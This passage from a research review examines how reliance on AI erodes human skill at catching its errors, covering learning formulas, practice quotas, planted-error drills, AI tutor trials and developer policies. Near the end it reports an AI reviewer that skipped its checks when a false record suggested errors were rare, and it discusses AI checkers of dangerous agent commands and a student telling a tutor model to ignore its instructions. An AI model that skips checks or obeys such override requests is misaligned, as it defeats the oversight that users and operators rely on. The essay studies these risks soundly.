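The formula assumes that people learn nothing from cases the AI gets right. This is hard to believe of a radiologist who reads a scan carefully before finding out that the AI agrees. Bauer relaxes the assumption by letting a case the AI got right teach some fraction, c, of what a failure teaches. In the formula, p then becomes p + c(1 − p). With g = f, the required shares are:

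| What a right answer teaches, compared with a failure (c) | AI fails 10% of the time | AI fails 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91% | 99% |
| A tenth as much | 84% | 90% |
| Half as much | 65% | 66% |
| Just as much | 50% | 50% |

If right answers teach half as much as failures, the AI's reliability hardly matters for keeping skills. Bauer thinks the true ratio, c, is low, citing a study in which inexperienced mammogram readers rated 79.7% of images correctly when the AI's suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. That result shows that wrong suggestions mislead people, but it doesn't measure how much they learn from checking right ones.

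The formula also assumes that the worker knows when the AI has failed. Users learn nothing from an error they never notice, so p should be the share of answers that are wrong and that the user notices. If 10% of answers are wrong and the user notices 50% of those errors, p is 5%, and the required share rises from 91% to 95%. If the user's skill then fades and they notice only 20% of the errors, the required share rises to 98%.

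The model may not fit experts. Singh and colleagues assume that anyone at least as good as the AI keeps their skill without practice, so the formula can't describe a senior lawyer who starts out better than the AI and loses skill from lack of practice.

In *Verification Learning Theory*, Trattner (2026) starts instead from the idea that people learn by checking, even when the AI is right. The theory concerns people who see an AI's verdict on whether evidence supports a claim, give their own answer, and then read a correct explanation from another source. For example, the claim might be that a sports drink helps people who don't exercise, when the only trial studied trained athletes. Someone who checks whether the trial studied the right people learns from doing so, while someone who copies the verdict may give the same answer but learns very little.

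According to this theory, an AI's reliability affects learning only by changing how often people check. In Trattner's simulations, people checked 16% of claims when they believed the AI was always right, 40% when they had been told that it sometimes erred (though it never did), and 57% when they also saw it err. They checked every claim when they were asked a question that they couldn't answer by copying the AI's verdict. In terms of Bauer's table, c is close to 1, so people need to check about half of their cases however good the AI is, but users of a reliable AI may choose to check far fewer.

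No people took part in these simulations, so the percentages follow from Trattner's assumptions. The theory also depends on people getting a correct explanation after every claim, which chatbot users rarely do. But it is easy to test, because it predicts that people who are told an AI sometimes errs will later be better at judging claims on their own, even if the AI made no mistakes while they practised.

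#### A fixed share of work without AI

A simpler rule would have people do a fixed share of tasks without AI. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, simulated such a rule for 20% of tasks and found that it preserved 92% more ability than having no rule. Because this gain is relative, the ability preserved could still be low. In the same simulations, a highly capable AI reduced average ability to 16% of the maximum, and 92% more than that would be only 31%.

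Park and colleagues assume that people learn from all practice, whether or not the AI would have failed at the task. Even so, their equation implies that people must practice on about 77% of tasks to keep their ability at 70% of the maximum if they learn and forget at equal rates, and on about half if they learn three times as fast as they forget. The rate of forgetting for each of the four fields comes from a single published result, so 20% is not a tested amount of practice. An employer doesn't know these rates for its own staff. It can start with as much practice as it has time for, test people without AI every few months, and add more practice if their scores fall.

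### Choosing which skills to keep

Nobody can practise everything, so the first decision is which skills matter. Tsim and colleagues propose sorting a trainee doctor's tasks into four groups:

- Substitute: the AI does a task that the trainee can't yet do or verify.
- Complement: the trainee already has the expertise and uses AI to extend it.
- Aid: the trainee does the reasoning, with AI as a support.
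- Non-negotiable: the trainee learns from a human expert, because the task needs judgement that AI lacks or because handing it over would harm the trainee's development too much.

The "substitute" group is the most obvious threat to catching errors, because the trainee can't check the result. Tsim and colleagues argue that trainees mistakenly put tasks in this group that they should reason through themselves. Trainees are also poor judges of where a task belongs. In a study the paper cites, at least 95% of 157 first-year medical students overestimated how well they had done with simulated patients. Supervisors should therefore decide which group each task belongs in, at least at first. Nobody has yet tested whether the scheme leads to better doctors.

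The skills most worth keeping for catching errors are those that checking requires and that no easy outside test can replace. A lawyer can let software format citations and use a database to confirm that a case exists. But a lawyer needs to keep reading judgments to be able to tell a court's ruling from a dissent, or to notice that a case is about a different question.

### Scheduled practice and drills

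Singh and colleagues list several ways institutions keep people in practice: providing settings without AI, requiring a minimum number of unaided cases before giving someone access, giving access in stages, and requiring people to commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem before they use AI on it.

Working without AI gives up the time it would have saved. If a chatbot cuts a task from 60 minutes to 20, doing 20% of the tasks by hand raises the average to 28 minutes, which many employers could accept. At 91%, the average is about 56 minutes, which leaves almost no reason to have the chatbot.

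When people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, they still get its help on every case, but they may not learn much. Trattner describes three experiments by Gajos and Mamykina (2022) in which people judged the nutrients in meals. Those who decided first and then saw the AI's recommendation and explanation learned no more than those who were only told whether they were right. People did learn from the AI's explanation when it came without a recommendation. An employer who wants staff to get practice as well as protection against bad advice could therefore show them the relevant considerations first and hold back the answer.

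When an AI rarely fails, people get little practice at dealing with its failures, and drills can provide that practice. An employer can plant errors in practice documents to see whether people notice them, or withdraw the tool for a day to see whether they can do the work without it. These drills test different skills, since a person may be able to write a sound brief but still miss a false statement in someone else's.

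The best argument for planted errors comes from studies of older automation. Trattner cites Bahner and colleagues (2008), who found that people who had experienced an aid's failures checked its advice more than people who had only been told about the failures. Planted errors may therefore work better than warnings, but they probably have to be repeated, because every right answer afterwards restores some of the user's trust.

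How much drills help depends on how people learn. In the formula by Singh and colleagues, using planted errors to raise the failure rate from 1% to 10% lowers the required share of cases only from 99% to 91%. If Trattner is right, the benefit could be much larger, because a few planted errors would make people check the other answers too and learn from every check. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026) builds planned encounters with AI failure and a protected core of basic skills into an engineering curriculum, but states that the intended benefits have not yet been demonstrated.

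Employers may give their staff less of this practice than they would like. In the model by Singh and colleagues, an employer whose workers can't leave gives the most practice to the least skilled, who are the cheapest to bring up to a useful level. The employer also cuts back on practice as the AI becomes more reliable. If workers can choose between employers and care about building skills, employers may instead compete for the most skilled by offering them more practice. Workers who want to stay in practice are therefore better off asking about it before they take a job.

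### Asking for explanations instead of finished work

Users can protect some of their practice by changing what they ask for. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews the relevant experiments. In one, by Contractor and Reyes (2026), access to an assistant raised 211 people's scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Most of the gain remained after a week. The gains were concentrated among people who asked for explanations. People who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had access to it.

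These people chose how to use the assistant, as Shen and Tamkin's developers did, so those who asked for explanations may have been more motivated. Fan points out that researchers have randomly assigned types of help but not how much of the thinking people do themselves. A person can read hints passively or work through a full answer line by line.

Users can also do the work themselves and have the AI assess it. Fan describes a trial by Kumar and colleagues (2026) in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by 0.98 SD, a very large effect. A lawyer could similarly draft an argument and then ask the chatbot to find weaknesses in it. The lawyer still gets the practice, and a wrong criticism does less harm than a wrong draft because the lawyer already has an argument to compare it with.

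Feedback can also be too indirect. Fan's review also includes a semester-long trial with 329 students. The odds that students revised their work were about three times as high when feedback gave specific instructions as when it only asked questions to prompt reflection. Beginners often didn't know what to do with the questions.

### Tutors that give hints

An AI tutor that gives hints has this approach built in, so it doesn't depend on the user's self-control. In the trial by Bastani and colleagues, such a design reduced the harm to pupils' later unaided work. Four large trials reported in 2026 tested whether AI tutors help in ordinary teaching.

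Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covers 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, half of the classes used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in about half of their lessons. Teachers set the goals, wrote the opening prompts, had pupils work in pairs, and led a discussion afterwards. Guiding questions appeared in 76.4% of Gemini's messages and direct solutions in 2.1%.

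*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Pupils who were behind in mathematics used the practice website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which coaches pupils without giving them answers. The comparison group had their usual remedial lessons.

*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) describes the American university trial, which gave some of 2,379 undergraduates access to an AI tutor built into their course. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 7,200 students in which instructors instead designed AI tools for their own classes.

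| Trial | How students used AI | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | In pairs, in lessons that teachers had planned around it | +0.26 SD on a mathematics test |
| Tennessee | If they chose to, while practising | +0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year |
| One US university | Through a tutor built into the course | −0.37 SD in final grades |
| 19 universities | Through tools designed by their own instructors | +0.32 SD on exams without AI |

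#### Why the results differ

The clearest difference between Sierra Leone and Tennessee is how much pupils used the tutor. In Sierra Leone, 69% of pupils in the Gemini classes used it for at least 12 hours. In Tennessee, 96% of pupils tried Khanmigo, but the median pupil messaged it on only a third of practice days and in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The gains were about what Khan Academy produces without AI, so the trial provides little evidence about what happens when pupils really use the tutor. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a companion experiment in which the most encouraging results came from building AI help into the practice routine, though the later gains were only marginally significant.

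The studies also differ in what the AI replaced. At the US university, students with the tutor were much less active on the course's website (by 0.90 SD), and Liu and colleagues suggest that the tutor reduced their engagement with existing learning activities. In Sierra Leone, teachers made the tutor one step of a structured lesson. In the 19-university trial, most instructors required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before they got an answer, and Li and colleagues found no significant change in engagement. A tutor doesn't have to displace other study. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports learning gains among 334 university students preparing for an exam.

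The exams in the 19-university trial are also a better test of what students could do unaided than the final grades in the US university trial. Final grades may include coursework and depend on how each instructor marks, and the US trial had only 30 instructors. When grades were compared across all courses, rather than between sections of the same course, the fall was 0.29 SD and was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

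Chance may also explain part of the contrast. The Sierra Leone result is consistent with a true effect from 0.03 to 0.49 SD, a range that includes the Tennessee result. Google was also testing its own product, although an outside organisation wrote and ran the tests. Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained more, so the lessons may have widened the gap between stronger and weaker pupils.

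The trials suggest that AI tutors help when teachers build them into lessons and require students to do some of the work. The trials don't show how much the hints helped, because no comparison class had an AI tutor that simply gave answers. Li and colleagues also could not tell which of their instructors' many designs worked. The trials tested whether students learned course material, not whether experienced workers kept a skill or caught a chatbot's errors.

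### What developers train chatbots to do

Most people at work use a general chatbot, which by default does what they ask. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the model should not foster reliance that isn't in a person's real interest, judged by whether the person would endorse that reliance if they thought about it. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, in which case Claude should just write it. If the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, Claude should take that into account.

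OpenAI's Model Spec has addressed emotional reliance since October 2025, telling models to support users' relationships with other people. On learning, it gives the example of a company that instructs the model to act as a mathematics tutor and give hints. The model should keep to hints even if a student tells it to ignore those instructions and solve the problem.

Both companies leave the decision about skills mostly to users, or to the business that sets up the chatbot. This respects people's choices, and a chatbot that turned every request into a lesson would be infuriating. But reflective endorsement is a weak safeguard against the loop between skill loss and missed errors. A lawyer may sincerely endorse handing all case reading to a chatbot because its drafts look good, when they look good partly because the lawyer has stopped noticing their errors. The lawyer's endorsement also leaves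 out the harm to clients. A developer can follow either rule without knowing whether users are losing skills.

### Skills that people can let go

People have given up skills before with little harm. Few adults do long division by hand, and many can no longer find their way with a paper map. Park and colleagues cite a study in which people who used satellite navigation more had a greater decline in spatial memory over three years, so giving up paper maps may have done some harm. But most drivers would still choose satellite navigation. Keeping a skill takes time that people could spend learning something more useful.

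The argument against practising these skills is stronger if AI checks AI better than people do, which is sometimes already the case. In Anthropic's test of coding agents, an automatic check blocked most of the dangerous commands, while few of the human testers rejected the dangerous command they saw. Spending years practising a skill would be a poor use of time if it made someone only slightly better at reviewing and still worse than the AI.

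Suppose a chatbot gets 50 of 1,000 answers wrong. A person who catches 40% of the errors misses 30, and an AI checker that catches 90% misses 5. If the person checks the answers after the AI checker does, 3 errors remain, so the person's skill prevents only 2 more errors per 1,000 answers.

That calculation assumes that the AI checker doesn't make the same mistakes as the chatbot. If both models misunderstand the same point of law, the checker will approve the mistake. Suppose it misses 20 of the 50 errors for this reason and catches 90% of the other 30. Then 23 errors get past it. A person who catches 40% of those prevents about 9, but one whose catch rate has fallen to 10% through lack of practice prevents only about 2. Lijo's AI reviewer had a related weakness. It often skipped its checks when a false record indicated that errors were rare.

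The comparison with calculators and maps also assumes that errors are rare or soon noticed, that the tool is available when people need it, and that people can judge the tool without the skill they give up. A calculator is almost never wrong, and a driver who follows a bad route soon notices, but an error in a contract may stay hidden for years. The assumptions mostly hold for mental arithmetic, although people still need to estimate roughly to notice when they have pressed the wrong key. They don't yet hold for legal reasoning or diagnosis.

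Even where an AI checker is better than people, someone has to confirm that it is and notice if this changes. Only some people need to keep the skill for this. A law firm could let most of its staff rely on the checker while a few lawyers continue to read judgments in full and grade a random sample of the briefs the checker has approved. Those lawyers would need to work on enough cases without AI to stay skilled, and the firm would have to train their successors before they retire.
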